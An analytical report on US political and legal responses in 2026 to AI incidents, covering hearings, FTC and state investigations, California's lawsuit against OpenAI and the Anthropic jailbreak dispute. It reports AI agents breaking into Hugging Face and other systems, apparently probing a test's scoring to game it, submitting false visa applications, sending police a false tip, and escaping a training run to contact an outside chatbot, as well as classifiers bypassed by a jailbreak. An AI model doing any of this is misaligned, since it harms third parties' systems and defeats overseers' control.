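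Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents there were, because companies may never report many of them. Hawley asked why the law shouldn't make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, replied that existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices might already cover some of that damage. He still wanted clearer legislation, because courts would otherwise take years to work out how those laws apply.

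Much of the debate then turned to whether stricter rules would let China get ahead. Congress does not appear to have subpoenaed Altman or passed a new law between the hearing and late November. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

### Government websites and visa forms

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models had read only public information and had not compromised the sites or obtained any SEC credentials, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Altman said the Hugging Face attack was still the most serious case OpenAI had seen.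 If the company's account is complete, he is probably right, since reading a public page does far less harm than breaking into a server.

Anthropic's agents went further on the State Department's website, where they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk, which cited The New York Times. The applications were for temporary visits and may have done little damage, but the agents had entered false applications into a real government system.

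Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described the administration's response in a television interview on 17 October. He leads the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump created on 4 October. Clayton said officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems, and prevent a recurrence. He did not say when officials had learned of the applications, so it is hard to judge how quickly they acted. MeriTalk's coverage mentions no penalty.

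Clayton said the case showed why his task force was considering mandatory incident reports. The task force discussed standards for them again in November, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had not announced a requirement.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions.

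A person with knowledge of the inquiry told The New York Times that the FTC planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which carries the Times report, adds that the FTC began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The break-in therefore can't have caused the investigation, though the FTC may have widened it afterwards.

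To bring a case, the FTC would have to show that an attack on a company like Hugging Face was an unfair or deceptive business practice. It could argue that the developer had misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, seemed unlikely to accept that an agent had acted on its own. He compared AI models to tools and said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. OpenAI could reply that nobody had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

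The FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, and no findings appear to have followed by late November.

### The state attorneys general

On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman. All were Republicans, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, covering the attack, any earlier intrusions, and any concerns staff had raised about safeguards. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and immediately stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

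The attorneys general did not require OpenAI to hand over documents, but they warned that courts could punish it in a later lawsuit if it failed to preserve them. Their demand to halt testing is harder to defend without limits, because a developer that never tests whether a model can attack computer systems won't know how dangerous the model is at release. The attorneys general left OpenAI a way to resume testing but did not specify what evidence would satisfy them.

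US officials knew of the incident largely from press reports and Hugging Face's account, and some of what they knew soon needed correcting. They described one agent that had broken in to steal an answer key, but METR later found hundreds of agents that were apparently trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. In a separate statement, the Iowa Attorney General accused OpenAI of having "downplayed the severity" of the breach. Numbers METR published three weeks later made that accusation look better founded.

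Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The announcement's headline called the incident a "massive" data breach, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's report that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Marshall does not appear to have published any results.

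California went furthest by suing OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and the company promised to provide information. He filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

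Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, let its agents get into other people's systems, and created a public nuisance (in law, conduct that harms a community). The incidents he cites involve the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has ruled on these allegations.

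He is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the order threatens the company much more because it could restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

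OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. His complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's agents also broke into outside organizations and Bonta has not sued Anthropic. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI kept testing after its own systems had raised alarms.

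Altman also rejected Bonta's description at a conference in November, but conceded that the Hugging Face incident was a complete mistake. He defended "iterative deployment", the idea that developers make AI safe by exposing it to real use, because some risks emerge only in real use. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he had moved a quarter of the engineers who build OpenAI's products to safety work. His defence fits the release of a chatbot better than this case, because OpenAI had not deployed the main model that attacked Hugging Face, and the test was supposed to keep it away from the real world.

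### What the letters and investigations added

Most of the important facts came from the companies, the victim or outside researchers. Investigators with legal powers added one that nobody had managed to get by asking:

| What became public | Who brought it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| The intruder was OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | 21 July |
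| About 700 agents took part | METR and Redwood, with access from OpenAI | 26 August |
| Agents had used a German website to communicate | Outside researchers | By 9 September |
| Models had interacted with US government websites | OpenAI | Late September |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | California's lawsuit | 16 November |

The letters from Congress may have pressured OpenAI to cooperate with METR and publish its own report. METR's report and OpenAI's both came out two days after Casar's first deadline. But OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, so it might have done both anyway. The replies to the letters seem to have added very little.

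California's figure is more valuable. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. Casar had asked for a count like this in August, and Blumenthal for a full list in September. The October subpoena is the most likely reason OpenAI gave California the number, though this is not clear.

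IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may be as minor as an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to reach. The incidents OpenAI left out of its public reports could be the trivial ones, or they could include some that it found embarrassing. Nobody outside the company and Bonta's office can tell without the list.

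The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI's ability to detect escapes had improved faster than its ability to stop them.

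Democrats, who signed most of the letters, take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could then subpoena the list. California's lawsuit could also bring the incidents into open court, but if Bonta and OpenAI settle early, the details of most may stay in the state's files.

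## What do officials' praise and criticism of developers do?

An official who criticizes a developer may be informing the public, bargaining, warning other companies or shifting blame. Officials can also pressure a company through statements or threats without taking formal legal action, a practice known as jawboning. In 2026 the administration usually combined statements about developers with formal powers, so it is hard to tell how much the statements achieved by themselves. Their effect on disclosure is the most worrying, because in October officials used some of their harshest language about a company that had just reported its own incidents.

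### Five statements and the evidence for them

On 15 June, three days after the order, Axios quoted an unnamed administration official who said "some of us" had wanted to give Anthropic a chance. The official said, "They screwed us," and accused the company of releasing Fable 5 while knowing that somebody might jailbreak it. That was true, but it would be true of any frontier model. The Decoder thought the accusation revealed more about the government's understanding of AI than about Anthropic. Officials also held Executive Order 14409 against the company, although review under the order was voluntary. They had better grounds for distrust in the dispute over who could use Mythos.

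David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar but still advised the administration, gave his account on 13 June. He wrote that Anthropic had not wanted to cooperate with "a reasonable safety request" to fix the jailbreak, in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduces. Both sides agree that Amodei did not take the model offline when officials asked, but they dispute whether he refused to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "we're not going to do anything", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Nobody has released notes of the calls. Anthropic did build a fix within about two weeks, but with its products offline.

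Gold reports that Sacks also found it "difficult to fathom" how anyone could call a jailbreak "not 'serious'" if it let people operate a cyber weapon. This criticism assumes that the jailbreak gave attackers the weapon, which was in dispute. Alex Stamos said he had seen the research and that it had "some valid findings" but showed no unique capabilities that would justify the government's reaction.

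President Trump was friendlier in an interview that Axios (2026) published on 19 June. Asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a national security threat, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had met Amodei at the G7 summit two days earlier and found him "nice" and "smart". According to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), he also said the company had "behaved very responsibly". The public evidence about the models had barely changed in that week, and the Commerce Department still barred every foreign national from using them. The only change Trump described was in his dealings with Amodei, though he may have heard better news in private or distinguished the company from its product.

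When his department lifted the controls on 30 June, Howard Lutnick posted that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI had tested the new safeguards by then, but Lutnick published no results. His post praised the joint work, but the word "approve" also implied that a release needed his department's approval, although the executive order of 2 June had declared that the United States was not creating a licensing regime (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

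In a television interview on 17 October, Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. He was discussing the visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that staff had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked the department's systems. Clayton's principle therefore fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than the visa applications. It is also simpler than the law, since courts have yet to decide how far a developer must pay for what its agents do unprompted.

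Officials do not appear to have publicly praised OpenAI or Google for handling an incident in 2026. Amazon came closest. Sacks called the company that found the jailbreak a trusted partner. Trump said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in, then added, "I think so far it's been very responsible." He could have meant Amazon, Anthropic or the whole process.

### The administration's case

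Anthropic itself had made much of the administration's argument. Herrera and Nolan report that the company had repeatedly described its Mythos-class models as superhuman at hacking and too dangerous for the general public. It then released one to the public with classifiers as the main barrier, and Amazon's researchers got past them within three days. Amazon had a strong financial reason to play the problem down, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but its chief executive reported the problem to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies also called officials, and a White House official said the NSA had checked the findings.

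Amodei answered that the jailbreak was minor. If officials had accepted this and a bank had then been attacked, they would have had to explain why they ignored a warning from one of the developer's own investors. Sacks wrote in his post that Anthropic's reaction was at odds with its reputation for safety. He had reason to say so, because a company that asks the public to take the dangers of its products seriously has little reason to complain when officials do.

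Anthropic's warnings about Mythos give officials a strong case for demanding answers urgently, and for speaking sharply if they don't come, but a weaker case for calling the company a bad actor, because it could be right both about this jailbreak and about Mythos being dangerous. The argument also puts candid developers at a disadvantage, since officials could not have quoted Anthropic's warnings against it if it had never given any.

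### Pressure on Anthropic and its rivals

Anthropic's tone changed quickly. On 12 June it publicly disagreed with the government and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. A week later, with both models still offline, it told Axios that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". By the end of the month it had promised officials early access to future models.

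The loss of its best products would explain most of this even without Sacks's remarks. But the company probably learned from officials' remarks what kind of concession they wanted. The source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." Officials also held Anthropic's choice of an outside expert against it, because they saw the expert as a "radical Democrat". Neither complaint bears on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic would probably have been right to conclude that it had to show deference as well as fix the classifier.

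Praise can apply pressure too. When Trump praised Amodei for responding quickly, he also said that people go to prison for this sort of thing. He said he had not ruled out using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

The day after the order, a person familiar with the matter predicted to Axios how rival developers would react: "Companies will not screw with the White House." The person called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime". Some of what followed fits the prediction. Sam Altman sat next to Trump at the G7 meeting and, according to Herrera and Nolan, had said nothing publicly about the dispute by then. OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

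Altman did complain about officials picking customers, so he was not too afraid to speak. OpenAI's compliance is also poor evidence about the effect of officials' words. The company had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so it would have had good reason to cooperate even if no official had spoken to the press. Rivals could draw a different lesson from July, when the White House said little in public about the break-in at Hugging Face.

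### Customers and investors

The best evidence of commercial harm comes from the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes the June order and warns that similar measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company also thinks its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

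Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Losing every federal customer would therefore barely reduce its sales. The much larger risk is that a bank or hospital hears the president call the company a possible threat and buys from a competitor.

Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico, says Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff.

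These warnings describe what could happen, and companies have a legal incentive to list every possible danger. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The financial figures show no obvious damage. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300 percent in a year and that estimates of its value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in June.

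Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and a yearly figure can't isolate what happened after one bad week. Customers who left may have been reacting to the shutdown itself, which Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called "deeply jarring" for developers. A business that lost its main programming tool for more than two weeks would have reason to look for a second supplier even without an official's insult.

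### Do harsh words discourage disclosure?

Anthropic discovered in late September that its agents had misused outside systems during tests. The agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the earliest in May, and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The State Department does not appear to have noticed the applications. Anthropic contacted the department about them on 8 October and published a report the next day.

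The Super Intelligence Force responded by calling the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent" in a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full. The task force told all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. It acknowledged that Anthropic had come forward but gave the company no credit for doing so.

Critics can argue that officials' criticism of developers punishes the firms that report most. Suppose a company suffers one unit of bad press and official anger if it discloses an incident, and five if somebody else exposes it. The company then does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one in five. If officials double the harm from disclosure by attacking companies that come forward, that threshold rises to two in five.

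That chance may be low for ordinary incidents. If California's complaint is right, OpenAI left more than 50 cases of lost control out of its public reports until the state's investigators asked.

The problem could reach individual employees as well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the June crisis began when an engineer truthfully answered "yes" to a compulsory question about jailbreaks on a form, and a reviewer without technical training raised the alarm. Amazon does not appear to have confirmed this story. If it is true, the next engineer who sees that question may be less willing to answer it truthfully.

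The reply is that silence does a developer far more harm once an incident surfaces. OpenAI's experience supports this. It acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim disclosed the break-in, and by November it faced a Senate investigation and a lawsuit by the state of California that dwells on the incidents it had not reported. Anthropic, whose agents also broke into outside organizations, had faced neither. The task force could add that it had criticized companies for delay rather than for disclosure, and that a company that reports promptly has nothing to fear.

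Both arguments have some force, and the evidence is a handful of cases. The company that disclosed less has faced the most serious legal consequences, while the administration has directed some of its harshest words at the one that came forward. But most of those legal consequences came from Congress and a state, not the administration. The task force could strengthen the incentive to report by condemning the false visa applications while thanking Anthropic for revealing them. It could also explain what counts as delay. Anthropic took roughly one to two weeks to notify the government, and officials never said whether that was too long.

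Companies may also worry about who will read their reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon. Another task force leader, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might reasonably worry that a warning meant to help the government respond would be used as evidence against it.

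### What the speakers stood to gain

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he had attacked Anthropic long before Fable 5. In October 2025 he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated AI's dangers to win rules that would hurt competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this accusation convenient for some other companies and for White House officials who want AI to advance faster. Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings.

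Eight months later, Sacks called one of Anthropic's models a cyber weapon. He could believe without contradiction that the company generally exaggerates AI's risks and that it had released something dangerous. But he had criticized Anthropic both for overstating those risks and for understating them, so his judgment deserves less weight than that of someone with no history in the dispute. In September he argued that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, according to KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). Jack Clark, the co-founder whom Sacks had attacked in 2025, replied that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but he did not say when or what it had slowed.

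The official who said "They screwed us" seems to have had a more personal interest. Anyone who had vouched for Anthropic inside the administration would have looked foolish after Amazon's warning, and could have protected themselves by saying the company had let them down. The official is anonymous, so this is impossible to check.

Amazon's interests point in several directions:

- As an investor, it loses money when Anthropic's products go offline.
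- As a seller of cloud services to government agencies, it wants officials to trust it and would face awkward questions if it had hidden a security problem.
- As a competitor, the description Trump used, it could gain customers while Fable 5 was unavailable.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes sabotage an unlikely explanation. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models, which suggests he wasn't trying to single out a rival. A wish to protect Amazon's standing with the government is a more plausible motive, and the warning could still have been sincere. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that the company had "snitched".

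None of this settles whether the jailbreak was serious. A biased speaker can be right, and Anthropic's own sources had at least as much at stake as Sacks. Officials could have reduced the problem by publishing CAISI's findings, since readers can check a test result without trusting the person who announces it.

### When criticism becomes unlawful coercion

Under the First Amendment, officials may criticize companies, even unfairly, but may not use threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that told book distributors which titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution and told them that the police had its lists. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done in response. The Court ruled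 this system of informal censorship unconstitutional.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that Maria Vullo, who oversaw insurance in New York, had privately offered to treat the insurance market Lloyd's leniently over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Vullo could condemn the NRA and urge companies to avoid it, but she could not use her power over those companies to punish its advocacy. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's authority, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and whether the listener took the words as a threat.

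Trump's 19 June interview fits much of that description. He had authority over every department that Anthropic was negotiating with. He mentioned prison, and when asked about the Defense Production Act, he replied, "I have the power to use a lot of things." He softened this by saying he might not need to. Anthropic responded with thanks, which could mean it felt either reassured or threatened.

Anthropic would have more trouble showing that Trump was trying to suppress or punish speech, because he was talking about how the company had handled a security flaw, and he complimented its chief executive. Anthropic could argue that a model is itself a form of expression. Herrera and Nolan note that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Extending that protection to a commercial service that runs on the company's own servers would go much further. Anthropic could also cite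 the Pentagon dispute, in which a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, though Nolan reports that an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Based on the interview alone, a court would probably find that Trump had stayed within the law.

The task force's statement of 9 October would be just as hard to challenge under these two cases. Its leaders called incident reporting "not optional" but named no penalty, and a week later Clayton still described mandatory reports as under consideration. They were also demanding more information from companies, not trying to silence anyone. A developer that objected would do better to ask which law authorized the demand.

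## Do the responses follow party lines?

Party is a poor guide to whether American politicians want tighter control of frontier models, but a better guide to whom they blame when something goes wrong. On 3 August 2026, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about the break-in and the June order. Both groups were alarmed, but the Republicans complained about a company and the Democrats mostly about the government.

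### The camps

The administration dislikes general rules for AI. It rescinded the Biden-era controls on model weights, made review under Executive Order 14409 voluntary, and has opposed binding safety mandates, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. It also helped to kill AI bills in Utah and Florida, states run by its own party, according to David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Yet it issued an order that took a commercial model away from every customer in the world. Officials may have thought that this case was an emergency. But the order also fits a preference for deciding case by case, since a published rule would have limited the officials as well as the companies.

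Some Republicans want firmer limits on developers. Josh Hawley opened the Senate's investigation of OpenAI in September. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described "intense bipartisan backlash against frontier AI models" at the time. Several Republican-controlled states have passed AI laws in the last two years, though Stauss considers the laws in Democratic states more far-reaching. Other Republicans doubt that legislation can work, as Morgan Luttrell did at the espionage hearing in 2025.

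Democrats mostly agree that the rules are too weak, but they disagree about what should replace them. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Greg Casar want to stop development of the most advanced systems until a regulator exists. Scott Peters, a moderate from California, told Politico that the discussion so far was "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Many Democrats also object to how the administration used the power it already had.

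Members of both parties have signed letters together. A bipartisan House group questioned Howard Lutnick about the June order, and Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing. Members can agree to request information, as they did here, more easily than they can agree on a rule. But the letters show that some Republicans were willing to challenge their own administration over Anthropic.

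### The five senators' letter

In the August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Senators Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accused the administration of being too passive about the break-in at Hugging Face and too arbitrary about Fable 5. An administration with no published standard could easily make both mistakes, although the two charges can look contradictory.

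The senators conceded that officials may have been responding to real security concerns in June, but objected that outsiders couldn't tell what the standard was. If companies can't predict when the government will restrict a model, developers may delay releases and customers may avoid relying on American models for important work. The senators argued that some of those customers will choose Chinese models, which are cheap, widely available and improving quickly. A security measure could then expose more businesses to Chinese espionage or censorship.

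This is plausible, but the senators' two pieces of evidence are thin. The first is that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist, which they did not name, roughly doubled after the June order. That reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. The second is that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model during the break-in because of the safeguards on American ones. The senators suggested that developers were "overcorrecting" because they feared the government, and Anthropic's post-June classifier did block more harmless requests. But nobody has shown that this classifier, or any change made under official pressure, hindered Hugging Face.

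Their questions are stronger than their evidence. They asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable flaw and a capability too dangerous to release, and how they would treat developers with similar models consistently. They asked what chance a company would get to present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked what law officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative, as in Anthropic's talks in June, and whether anyone keeps a proper record of such demands.

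The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) is more partisan in its title than in the contents of the letter. Most of the letter is about beating China and protecting American companies. Many Republicans could have signed it, but none did. The administration does not appear to have published a reply.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

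Many people read the June order in light of an earlier fight. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The contract talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label is for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, and it lets the Pentagon keep those products out of its contractors' work.

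Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." She was also struck that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which officials would have been unlikely to do if they truly feared that the company would sabotage its software.

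On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the laws do. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die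 if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought the Washington law also required malicious intent.

The courts disagreed about motive, which the wording of the laws can't explain. Lin found retaliation. The appeals panel agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, concluding that Hegseth was reacting to the failed negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes these findings as inconsistent. The Pentagon's explanation is somewhat persuasive, since a customer may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It is harder to see why rejecting those terms required a security designation that also affected other companies' contracts.

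On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 10 November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). That argument is awkward support for the panel's decision, because the panel had found no link between the designation and Anthropic's safety advocacy. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

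In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by late November. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, until it does, the California injunction stands but the other designation stays in force, so defence contractors still have to comply with it.

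The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much, and in June the Commerce Department objected that the company restricted its model too little. In both disputes, officials asked for something and Anthropic did not agree. That could reflect a grudge against Anthropic, or an administration that reacts sharply to any company that refuses it.

### Did Anthropic get harsher treatment than OpenAI?

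The clearest comparison is between the two incidents that prompted the most official activity in 2026:

| | Fable 5 jailbreak | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the laboratory | None known | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems, got into five customer datasets, and accessed accounts on four other services |
| Release status of the model | Public for three days | Main model was internal, and no customer had it |
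| Who reported it | Amazon, privately, to the Treasury Secretary | Hugging Face, publicly; OpenAI admitted its role five days later |
| Was the danger continuing? | Yes, in officials' view, as long as customers had access | The attack had ended, but OpenAI could still run similar tests |
| Time to official action | About a day from Amazon's warning to the order | Ten days from OpenAI's admission to a letter from two House members, and 13 to the attorneys general's letter |
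| Legal act | Federal licence requirement, binding at once | No known federal order; subpoenas from Alabama and California, and a lawsuit by California |

This looks backwards if judged by harm alone, and political hostility is an obvious explanation. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, a White House adviser had attacked it for months, and Ghaffary and Eastland described its relationship with the administration as already tenuous. OpenAI had better connections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republican campaigns.

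But the table compares two companies and two kinds of incident at once, so it can't show which of those differences mattered. Two other cases help to separate them.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a set of agent break-ins. If officials wanted a reason to punish Anthropic, the break-ins gave them a much better one than Amazon's jailbreak, because they involved real victims. No federal order appears to have followed, so the administration seems to have treated the two companies alike on agent break-ins, at least in July and August.

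The other is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June. Officials also restricted the release of a powerful model from the company they supposedly favoured. They asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, but OpenAI agreed, whereas Amodei had not agreed to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked him to.

These cases suggest that officials cared mostly about who could access a powerful model. A foreign intelligence service can gain access to a released model. Before Amazon called, officials had reportedly worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos.

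Timing may have mattered as well. Some officials resented that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse planned under Executive Order 14409, and they had a reason to show that bypassing the voluntary process had consequences. OpenAI came second, which could explain its cooperation even if officials did not favour it.

Hostility to Anthropic remains the best explanation for some details. Judge Lin asked whether the Pentagon's later behaviour fitted its stated fear, and the same test gives a mixed result for the June order. The administration lifted the controls once Anthropic had a new classifier, which fits a worry about the jailbreak, but it let foreigners back without a nationality check, which doesn't fit a worry about foreign access. It also gave Anthropic only hours to respond to a finding weaker models could reproduce. A company on better terms with the White House might have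 got more time.

Bad relations probably made the June order faster and harsher, but they don't explain why the federal government did so little about Hugging Face. A simpler explanation is that the government had no ready legal tool for an attack by a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

### What voters wanted

In NBC's exit poll for the 3 November election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that 56 percent in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. National Law Review describes this as broad bipartisan support, but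 does not name the pollster, give the question or break down the answers by party.

A majority that large almost certainly includes many Republicans, but it doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats want the same thing, or want it equally strongly. The exit polls also cover only people who voted, in a year when the electorate swung heavily to the Democrats. The 56 percent figure combines AI with data centres, which forty-three cities voted to restrict. Many people oppose data centres because of the effect one would have on their own town, and some of them may have no opinion on jailbreaks.

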